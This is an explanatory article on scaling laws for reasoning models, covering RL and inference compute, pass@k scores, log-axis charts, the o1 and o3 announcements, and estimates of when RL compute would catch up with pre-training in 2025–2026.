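# Scaling laws for reasoning models and the speed of AI model development in 2024 and 2025

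## Reasoning models and how to read a scaling curve

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and announced a successor, o3, about three months later. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming rose quickly in those months and through 2025. Some observers concluded that AI progress had moved onto a new, steeper curve. Others thought that companies were making easy gains that could not be repeated, or were mostly paying for longer answers. All of them argued from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources that went into it.

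### From predicting text to solving problems

Training begins with pre-training. The model receives a very large body of text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers measure success by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a worse loss of 2.30.

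The product of this stage is a base model. It can continue almost any text plausibly, and now and then the continuation of a hard problem is a correct solution. Reinforcement learning (RL) builds on those occasional successes. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed public account of the method: DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a model called R1-Zero, which went from base model straight to RL, with no human-written solutions to imitate. For each question the procedure draws 16 attempts from the current model. A simple program scores them, by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics or by running test cases in programming, and adds a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Each attempt then gets a number, its advantage:

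advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Wolfe notes in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that if every attempt is right, none stands out from the group and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same holds if all 16 are wrong. The method therefore depends on problems that the model can already solve some of the time, which is one reason people still argue over whether RL creates ability or brings out ability the model gained in pre-training.

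R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a United States high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

Responses grew steadily longer during training, into the thousands of tokens, although the reward contained no term for length. This is probably because a language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a problem with many steps needs many tokens. Attempts that include intermediate steps, checks and backtracking from dead ends are longer, but they reach the correct answer more often on hard problems, so training reinforces them. DeepSeek-AI reports that checking and the search for alternative approaches appeared without anyone teaching them. When the trainers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, response length and accuracy both jumped.

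Greater length alone does little to improve accuracy, though. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports an attempt to reward longer responses directly in a small model that answers questions about images. The responses grew, but accuracy stayed about the same. The original algorithm also averages the update over the tokens of each response, so a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Wolfe lists this among the biases that later versions were designed to remove. Some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses may come from this bias rather than from better reasoning.

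### Paying once and paying every time

Reasoning models gave developers two new ways to use compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* identifies these as RL during training and inference during deployment. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, had already charted AIME accuracy against each.

A company uses RL compute once, during training, and every later answer benefits. It uses inference compute on every question, and the amount grows with the length of the chain of thought and the number of attempts.

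Training a model takes roughly 6 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per parameter per token, and running it takes roughly 2. Pre-training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, and an answer of 10,000 tokens, including the chain of thought, takes twenty times that. The total compute used to answer users' questions exceeds that of pre-training after about 420 million of the longer answers, or more than 8 billion of the shorter ones. A results table doesn't show whether a better score came from more RL compute, which is spent once during training, or from longer answers, which take more compute every time the model is used. In practice the two often occur together, because RL of this kind tends to produce a model that writes more.

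Developers can also spend inference compute on repeated attempts, and this gives rise to two scores that are easy to confuse. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over the benchmark. At p = 5%, sixteen attempts bring the chance to 56%.

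Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@10 scores. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% on both. A model with an even chance on every problem also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%. Real benchmarks fall between these cases, with a long tail of problems that a model almost never solves. Several groups have found that the chance of failing a single problem shrinks exponentially with k, while the score for the whole benchmark improves much more slowly, along a power law. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes this pattern to the long tail.

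Pass@k also assumes somebody can recognise the right answer among the k. When nobody can, a common substitute is to take the most common answer. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt per problem and 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. The 83% is not a pass@64 score, which would count a problem as solved if any of the 64 attempts were right.

### The power law for loss

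The habit of drawing such curves comes from pre-training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew, the compute trend holding over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In its simplest form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as the basic definition, the law is

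L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The floor exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. Subtract it, take logarithms of both sides, and the formula becomes a straight line with slope −α, which is why the charts in this literature usually have logarithmic scales on both axes. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without a floor, but wrote that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

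The exponent of a scaling curve matters more than its smoothness. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent for compute, α, at about 0.050. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰). Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, emphasizes this figure and argues that the laws are impressively regular but describe poor returns. Companies kept scaling anyway because they had so much room to spend more, and because a modest fall in loss could make a model much more useful.

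Earlier scaling research shows that a fitted curve can depend on how the training runs were set up. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute for bigger models, with a tenfold increase going towards 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of one schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) in all its runs, whatever their length. Loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point, and this error skewed the advice towards larger models.

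To test their own advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It used the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the confidence intervals around the fitted constants. The straight line was real, but the most expensive advice people drew from it was wrong and went uncorrected for two years.

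### Why accuracy needs a different curve

The o1 charts plot accuracy, not loss, and accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A power law in which accuracy grows with compute has no upper limit, so at some finite budget it predicts a score above 100%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that accuracy on some common benchmarks first accelerates with compute and then slows down, which a plain power law cannot do. Multiple-choice tests also raise the floor, since guessing among four options scores about 25%.

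A power law can fit benchmark accuracy if the accuracy is suitably transformed first. Krajewski and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, then fitted the power law to its negative logarithm, which shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. They used this fit to forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, with an average error of about two percentage points. That is a good result, but the extrapolation was short, and they had trained the models themselves under controlled conditions. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined a wider set of existing data on how benchmark scores vary with pre-training loss and found a close fit to a linear law, after transformation, in only 39% of cases.

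Forecasts are least reliable near the bottom of the curve, because small models score close to zero on hard tests and those scores show no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a model trained with 10²³ FLOP that scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A standard fit to models with up to a tenth of that compute predicted a score 12 points too low. Giving the small models partial help with the solutions raised their scores enough to show a trend that the plain benchmark had missed, and models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP were then enough for a forecast within 3 points.

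### Reading a logarithmic axis

Each step along an ordinary axis adds the same amount, while each step along a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same amount, usually ten. Charts of computer chips often have a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line means that the chips are improving exponentially. The o1 charts instead have a logarithmic horizontal axis, which shows compute, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

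An imaginary model scores 30% with 1 unit of compute and gains 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. The last column shows a second imaginary model, whose accuracy follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100%.

| Compute (units) | Straight line on a logarithmic axis | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 45% | 45% |
| 100 | 60% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 75% |
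| 10,000 | 90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 105% | 92% |

On the straight line, the first 15-point gain requires a budget of 10 units, the second 100 and the third 1,000, so each gain requires ten times the budget of the one before. Researchers in this field call this relation log-linear, though statisticians would call it linear-log, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known puzzle benchmark for AI, described OpenAI's inference chart as showing a linear rise in accuracy for an exponential rise in compute. This relation cannot continue indefinitely either, because by the final row the imaginary model would be solving an impossible 105% of the problems.

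The S-shaped curve is a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. Up to 1,000 units, it differs from the straight line by little more than a point. Real measurements are noisier than that, so nobody could tell the two apart until they diverge beyond 1,000 units. Ord observes in the log-x essay that benchmark curves of this kind tend to look straight between about 20% and 80%, which is also where most published points lie. A sigmoid can also level off below 100%. With a ceiling of 80%, the curve would bend sooner, and the early points might show little sign of it.

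This is a practical problem in RL research. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fits a sigmoid, while other groups fit a straight line. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits both to the same training runs and finds that they are often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. The choice of formula hardly affects the description of past results, but it greatly affects the forecast.

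The dispute over reasoning models is about three questions. The first is whether the early part of a scaling curve predicts later gains. The second is what release dates show about the pace of progress, since a company can launch a model earlier than planned or use ten times the compute for the next one. The third is how far the trend can be extrapolated, since it was little more than a year old at the end of 2025 and a line and a sigmoid may fit all of it equally well.

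## The view that reasoning opened a new and faster scaling curve

In the autumn of 2024, before o3 appeared, many people who followed AI suspected that scaling no longer brought worthwhile gains. Journalist Garrison Lovely's *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* (The Obsolete Newsletter, December 2024) described a wave of reports that scaling up models like GPT-4 no longer brought proportional gains. In *Import AI 395*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, dismissed most of this as "strange reporting" but agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had.

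Smaller benchmark gains could have two causes. The larger models might have had a higher loss than the power law predicted, or they might have reached the predicted loss but gained fewer points from the improvement. The power law covers only loss, so it doesn't determine how many more problems a model will solve as its loss falls.

Later evidence suggests that pre-training had become harder to scale but had not stopped improving. Ord wrote for Forethought in January 2025 that scaling had run into challenges since GPT-4 and that no model much larger than GPT-4 had yet appeared. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported later in 2025 that compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers were also getting more out of each unit of compute. DeepSeek-V3, the base model under R1, came close to leading American models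 on some tasks after a training run that cost about $6 million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei called V3 a more important innovation than R1. It is still unclear whether the large runs of 2024 fell short of their predicted loss, because finding out would require the loss curves from those runs, and neither Lovely nor Clark presented any.

The optimists could therefore accept that bigger base models were bringing smaller gains than before. They argued that companies now had something else to scale.

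### Two charts without numbers

OpenAI published the original evidence with o1 in September 2024, in two scatter plots. One plots o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the points in both plots rise in a roughly straight line. OpenAI wrote that o1 "consistently improves" with more of either kind of compute.

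OpenAI removed the numbers from both compute axes, so readers can see the shape of the trend but not how many FLOP any point took, or whether the RL run was large or tiny compared with pre-training. The scale matters because a straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor, which is much easier when starting from a small amount. OpenAI also wrote that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", but didn't name them.

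GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved an average of 1.8 of the 15 AIME problems, while o1 averaged 11.1 with a single attempt at each. When OpenAI drew 1,000 attempts per problem and used a trained scoring model to choose among them, o1 reached 13.9. A version of o1 with extra training in programming also did better with more attempts. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, it scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

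A few months later, DeepSeek published independent evidence for the training curve, along with enough detail for others to try the method. R1-Zero's AIME accuracy also rose during RL, and Epoch AI judged the rise to be roughly log-linear in training steps. Steps only loosely track compute, because R1-Zero's responses lengthened during training and later steps therefore took more computation. The training curve is the best-supported part of the optimistic case, but the evidence comes from problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for reasoning training when it wrote.

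### The o3 announcement

When OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024, it showed another chart of AIME accuracy against training compute, with both o1 and o3 on it. The final version of o3 was plotted at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain the chart beyond what was on the slide, but Epoch AI argued that the compute axis almost certainly showed only RL compute and left out pre-training. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. Epoch AI reasoned that a model with so little total training would do very badly on the AIME, and that OpenAI would have had no reason to train a series of o1 models from base models that had barely started pre-training.

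If Epoch AI is right, the chart extends the September trend by another factor of ten, and scores kept improving. But the chart doesn't isolate the effect of RL compute. OpenAI did not say whether o3 used a different base model from o1 or trained on better problems, and either change could have raised its score. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, attributed o3's strength to "further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1", which fits the chart but is the company's own account.

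OpenAI also announced the benchmark results below, which are its own claims. The figures come from Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*, except for o1's Codeforces rating, which Willison copied from a slide during the livestream.

| Test | What it contains | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School competition mathematics | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 78.0% | 87.7% |
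| Codeforces | Competitive programming (Elo rating) | 1,891 | 2,727 |
| FrontierMath | Unpublished, very hard mathematics | 2% (best earlier model) | 25.2% |

The AIME and GPQA figures in the o1 column match those OpenAI published in September for a majority vote over 64 attempts. On single attempts, o1 scored 74.4% on the AIME and 77.3% on GPQA. The AIME gain therefore depends on how OpenAI ran o3. If o3's 96.7% was also a majority vote, the gain was 13 points, and if it was a single-attempt score, the gain was 22. Thirteen points is two more problems on a 15-problem exam. o3's score was also close to the maximum, which left little room for the AIME to measure further progress.

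Codeforces scores had more room to rise. Under the standard Elo formula, a contestant rated 836 points above another would finish ahead about 99 times in 100. o3's rating would have placed it 175th among human competitors. But according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI obtained that rating with a consensus vote over an undisclosed number of attempts, so extra inference compute may account for some of the rise.

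The FrontierMath result surprised specialists most. Epoch AI had introduced the benchmark only the month before, with hundreds of original problems that it kept unpublished so they would stay out of models' training data. About a quarter are comparable to problems in the hardest student competitions, half require serious graduate-level knowledge, and the rest are research problems. In a post reprinted in *o3 oh my* (Mowshowitz, 2024), Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that o1-preview had solved about 2% on the first attempt and about 6% with eight attempts per problem. His median forecast for a model reaching 25% had been the end of 2025, and o3 did so a year early. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Lovely that he too had expected it to take more than a year.

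OpenAI had been involved in creating FrontierMath, however, which caused some controversy over the result. The score was also OpenAI's own, and in December the public could not yet use o3 to check it. But ARC Prize independently verified that o3 scored 75.7% on its semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% using about 170 times as much inference compute. Clark called the cost of running o3 perhaps the only important caveat to the announcement.

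### From a straight line to fast progress

On their own, the charts show that progress is expensive, since each equal gain takes ten times the compute of the one before. The optimistic reading becomes persuasive when its proponents also claim that companies had so far spent very little on RL.

Suppose a score rises by 15 points with every tenfold increase in RL spending. Going from $100,000 to $1 million takes an extra $900,000, while the same 15-point gain from $100 million to $1 billion takes an extra $900 million. A company that already spends tens of millions of dollars on pre-training can pay for the early steps out of its existing budget and run them on chips it already has, without waiting for a new data centre.

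Early increases in RL compute can also come quickly. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs take about 20 months to grow tenfold. If the o3 chart does show RL compute, OpenAI increased it tenfold in a few months. So the argument only requires that companies can move along the RL curve faster than the pre-training curve for a while, even if the RL curve is no steeper.

People at OpenAI treated the speed of progress as the main news. Noam Brown, a researcher there, noted that the company had announced o1 just three months earlier and wrote, "We have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue." His colleague Jason Wei contrasted those three months with the pre-training paradigm, which had produced a new model every one to two years. Mowshowitz thought a fair count would be closer to four or five months after allowing for safety testing, which he still found "scary fast".

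Three months between two announcements is too short to establish a rate of progress, so Brown's claim that the trajectory would continue needed other support. That support presumably came from what OpenAI's researchers could see inside the company: the cost of the runs, the results of the next ones, and how much room remained. None of that was public. Epoch AI therefore gave the insiders' confidence real weight, and thought it very likely that o3 was not at the ceiling in either scale or capability. Such statements are reasonable evidence about the next model or two, but much weaker evidence about the years after that, which the researchers could not see either. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to encourage belief in a long run of rapid gains.

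Three days after the announcement, Clark predicted that AI progress would be faster in 2025 than in 2024. He expected the new method to add to the gains from the old one, because developers could scale up RL and also apply it to better base models. In his view scaling had continued, and "if anything the curve has steepened", provided that one counted the compute used after training as well as during it. He added that almost nobody was "pricing in" how drastic the progress would be. Clark did not name a measure for comparing the two years, so a reader who looked at competition mathematics could reach a different verdict from one who looked at office work.

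Some published evidence supports the idea that RL adds to pre-training rather than replacing it. R1 was DeepSeek-V3 trained further, and RL only works if the base model can already solve some of the problems. OpenAI had disclosed too little about o3's base model and RL training for outsiders to tell how much a better base model and more RL would gain together.

### Amodei's crossover point

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest version of the argument. He distinguished ordinary scaling, in which a company spends more and moves up a curve, from two other kinds of change. The first is a better technique or better hardware that shifts the whole curve, so that the same result costs less. He guessed that such improvements shift the curve by about a factor of four a year. He argued that companies spend the savings on training better models because more capable models are so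 valuable.

Companies also changed what they scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pre-training, and in 2024 they added RL on chains of thought. Amodei wrote that every company was still spending only a small amount on the RL stage and that "$1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". Companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He called this a "crossover point", at which a powerful method was early on its scaling curve and could improve quickly.

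Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases in spending. If each brought a gain like the one from o1 to o3, and companies made them at roughly the same pace, progress would be very rapid. This is the strongest form of the optimistic case, and it depends heavily on the $1 million figure. Amodei did not say that any particular model had cost that much. Epoch AI could not tell whether he meant a real training run or a hypothetical one, and noted that his view of other companies' spending was presumably a guess informed by Anthropic's own data. The main outside check was an estimate, based on DeepSeek's published account, that R1's RL stage had also cost about $1 million. That supports his figure for R1 but doesn't show what OpenAI had spent on o1 or o3.

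Amodei's essay was also defending a policy, American export controls on advanced chips, at a time when DeepSeek's success had led many people to doubt that such controls worked. If R1 was cheap to produce because the method was new, then its low cost was little guide to future costs, and access to chips would decide who led once everyone had moved further up the curve. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from a policy research organisation, likewise described RL-based reasoning as early in its scaling curve, again in an argument about export controls. The claim may still be right, but agreement between advocates of the same policy is weak independent evidence for it.

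Amodei expected the "crossover" period, in which several companies could produce good reasoning models cheaply, to end soon as they all moved up the curve, but he did not conclude that progress would then slow. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and cost at least tens of billions of dollars.

### Solved problems as training data

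Pre-training draws on human-written text, and the supply of good text is limited. Reasoning models can produce some of their own training material, which gave optimists a reason to expect improvement to continue after the cheap increases in compute ran out.

A developer gives the current model a large set of problems with known answers and has it attempt each one many times. A program discards the attempts with wrong answers, and the developer trains the next model on the remaining chains of thought, which serve as worked solutions. That model starts from a higher level and solves some problems its predecessor could not, so it supplies solutions to harder problems for training the model after it.

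This can work even when the current model is unreliable, because the model can attempt a problem many times. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, 64 independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one correct solution. The next model can learn from that solution and may then need only one or a few attempts. The developer can therefore use the inference compute once, internally, and give every user a lasting improvement without their paying for 64 attempts.

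In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett described correct reasoning traces as a powerful source of training data for both ordinary language models and reasoning models. He noted that even the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok-3 did well on the 2025 AIME, which suggested to him that xAI had trained it on the output of reasoning models. Developers who disclosed their methods provide firmer evidence. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra partly on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both companies then added an RL stage that used less than 1% of the pre-training compute, and both models scored impressively.

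These cases show that one model can learn from another's reasoning, but in both the developer used solutions from an existing strong reasoning model to catch up. The optimistic argument holds only if the leading model can produce solutions that a still better model can learn from, and if this can be repeated. OpenAI did not say that it had built o3 this way. Mowshowitz said that if o3 had learned mainly from o1's output, that would be a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, but that he did not know whether this had happened.

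The process also needs a steady supply of problems that the current model solves only some of the time, so the problems have to get harder as the model improves. Each problem needs an answer that a program can check, but checking only the final answer will let through some solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Barnett accepted the constraint but was still very optimistic. He expected much better results soon, as companies raised their RL budgets by a few more orders of magnitude. He saw about a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove arbitrary mathematical theorems better than the best human mathematicians. But he expected AI progress on most economically valuable work to lag well behind, because a company can easily check a proof but has no comparable way to check whether a video is edited well.

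## The view that the fast start was a one-time catch-up in compute

Barnett's forecast relied on companies increasing their RL compute by a few more orders of magnitude. In May 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, tried to estimate how many remained. He agreed that the next few increases could bring large gains, but doubted that the pace could last. A company can increase RL compute tenfold every few months only while RL is a small part of its training compute. Once RL uses as many chips as pre-training, it can't grow much faster than total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

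The drop would be steep, because tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold in a year. On a log-linear curve where each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a year at that pace adds 45 points, while a year of fourfold growth adds 9. Progress would therefore slow to a fifth of its earlier speed even if the curve stayed the same.

### How far behind was RL?

The date of the slowdown depends on how far RL compute was below that of the largest training runs, which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's chart showed that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1 but gave no absolute figure for either. So Josh You looked at models whose developers had disclosed more, starting with DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1.

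His figure for R1 came from Ege Erdil, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Erdil first estimated how much text the model generated during RL:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2 × 10¹² tokens

DeepSeek-V3, the base model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Erdil assumed 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. Half of that was for the training update and half for generating the text, which takes twice the usual compute because of V3's unusual attention mechanism. He estimated the total at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to pre-train V3, and the cost at around $1 million.

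Erdil took the number of steps and the average length from charts in DeepSeek's paper. The paper didn't give the numbers of questions and attempts, so he borrowed them from DeepSeek's earlier work, and he called this the biggest uncertainty in his calculation. He thought the true figure might easily be half as large.

R1-Zero's RL training used much less compute than Erdil estimated. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published later in 2025, states that each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. That makes 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps, compared with the 524 million that Erdil's assumptions imply. With his other figures unchanged, RL compute falls to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. His average of 4,000 tokens per answer may be too low, because R1-Zero's answers grew long towards the end of training, but even an average of 10,000 would only bring the total to about 1.6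 × 10²² FLOP.

Erdil's dollar estimate was more accurate than the FLOP estimate. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported DeepSeek's own figure for training R1 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Erdil's estimates were therefore too high by a factor of three to four in dollars and tens in FLOP.

The two errors differ because chips do far less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pre-training. In RL, a model generates its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle, whereas pre-training processes long passages in parallel. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that pre-training achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed, and that RL achieves 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in an appendix.

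The size of the gap between RL and pre-training compute depends on the unit. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Erdil used, $294,000 buys 147,000 hours, which is 5.5% of the 2.66 million hours he calculated for V3's pre-training. In FLOP, R1-Zero's share was probably below 1%. Chip-hours are arguably the better unit for this argument, because a company is limited by how many chips it has.

### Models that learned from other models

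Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra also scored about as well as R1 and o1. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), its RL stage took about 140,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The run used 576 chips, so it would have lasted about ten days. Josh You assumed that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed and estimated 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which he rounded to 10²³. At 10% of peak speed, the run would have used 5 × 10²² FLOP. Both estimates are under 1% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia developed Ultra from.

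Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less compute in its RL stage, which ran for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. Josh You guessed from the midpoint of a chart that attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, which gives about 460 million tokens in total. For a model with 14 billion parameters, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even if the guessed length is off by a factor of two or three, the total is still thousands of times smaller than Nvidia's.

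Both models had learned from the solutions of stronger reasoning models before their RL stage began. Nvidia's training set had about 3.9 million such examples, and the compute used to find those solutions by trial and error was spent in training the teacher. An RL stage of only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a strong reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that o1 also needed very little RL and that OpenAI had a great deal of room to scale it up.

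Copying also has a limit. Nvidia's researchers found that fine-tuning on R1's solutions brought their model close to R1 but not past it. They needed RL to go further, and with it the model beat R1 on the science test GPQA Diamond. The Nvidia figure is therefore a little more informative than the Microsoft one, because it shows roughly how much compute one team used to get from just below its teacher to just above it. When OpenAI built o1, no stronger reasoning model was publicly available to copy, so R1-Zero, which also had no teacher, is a better comparison.

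Even R1's compute may be a poor guide to o1's. Josh You took OpenAI's much higher price for o1 as a sign that it was the larger model. Larger models need more compute per token of RL. DeepSeek also had fewer chips and more reason to economise on compute. But OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have had the more efficient method.

Amodei's essay implies an upper limit on RL spending at the time, because he wrote that companies were still working towards RL budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars. V3's pre-training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $6 million, and at that price hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Josh You concluded that o1's RL stage, and most likely o3's, was smaller than the largest training runs, but probably not by many orders of magnitude. However, the conversion uses pre-training prices, and DeepSeek's later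 figures show that a dollar buys far fewer FLOP in RL.

### When the two would meet

Suppose RL compute stands at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest runs at 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of 167, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. RL compute that grows tenfold every four months gains 0.25 orders of magnitude a month. The largest runs, growing fourfold a year, gain 0.05. The gap therefore closes by 0.20 a month:

2.2 / (0.25 − 0.05) ≈ 11 months

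An eleven-month catch-up would end in late 2025 if counted from R1's release in January 2025, or in the spring of 2026 if counted from Josh You's article. He wrote that RL compute would probably catch up with overall training compute by 2026 if the leading reasoning models were near R1's scale and RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months.

The next table gives the number of months for several starting points, always with a frontier of 10²⁶ FLOP that grows fourfold a year.

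| RL compute at the start (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ | R1-Zero, from DeepSeek's later disclosure | 15 | 21 | 28 |
| 10²³ | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| 6 × 10²³ | R1, as Erdil estimated it | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | o3, if o1 was at the level above | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The estimate for R1 was probably wrong by a factor of between 40 and 100, but an error of 100 delays the catch-up by only 7 to 13 months, because growth of a thousandfold a year quickly closes almost any gap. The argument is therefore much more robust than the evidence for it. For tenfold growth every four months to last five years, RL compute would have had to start twelve orders of magnitude below that of the largest runs, and not even Phi-4-reasoning used that little.

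The growth rate is less certain because it is based on a single pair of models, o1 and o3. It also relies on the four months between their releases, which may differ from the time between their training runs. If OpenAI had taken a year to increase RL compute tenfold, closing the gap from 6 × 10²³ would take more than five years. The slowdown would then be far off, but RL compute would also have grown more slowly than the optimists believed.

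### What companies spent later

In July 2025, two months after the article, xAI gave the most direct evidence that the gap was closing. When it launched Grok 4, the company said it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3, according to The Information's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), which summarises a technology talk show, reported that xAI had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training and called this an industry first.

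If both statements are right and the two models had pre-training runs of similar size, Grok 3's RL stage had already used about a tenth as much compute as its pre-training. That would mean at least one company had scaled up RL much further by early 2025 than one would infer from R1. xAI then did most of the remaining scale-up in about five months.

The cost of Grok 4's RL training is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that training the model took 246 million H100-hours and $490 million in total, but warned that xAI's public statements are often vague. The estimate doesn't separate RL from pre-training. If half the hours went to RL, that stage took 123 million hours, nearly 900 times Nvidia's figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and cost about $245 million. That would match the "hundreds of millions" that Amodei had described as a goal six months earlier. The RL stage would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁶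 FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of peak speed, or about 4 × 10²⁵ at 10%. So even with equal chip time, RL could use far fewer FLOP than pre-training, though more efficient software could narrow the gap.

Once RL takes half the compute budget, a company can only double its RL compute by reallocation, even if it gives up pre-training altogether and reuses an old base model. Any further increase has to come from more chips, longer runs or better use of the chips it has.

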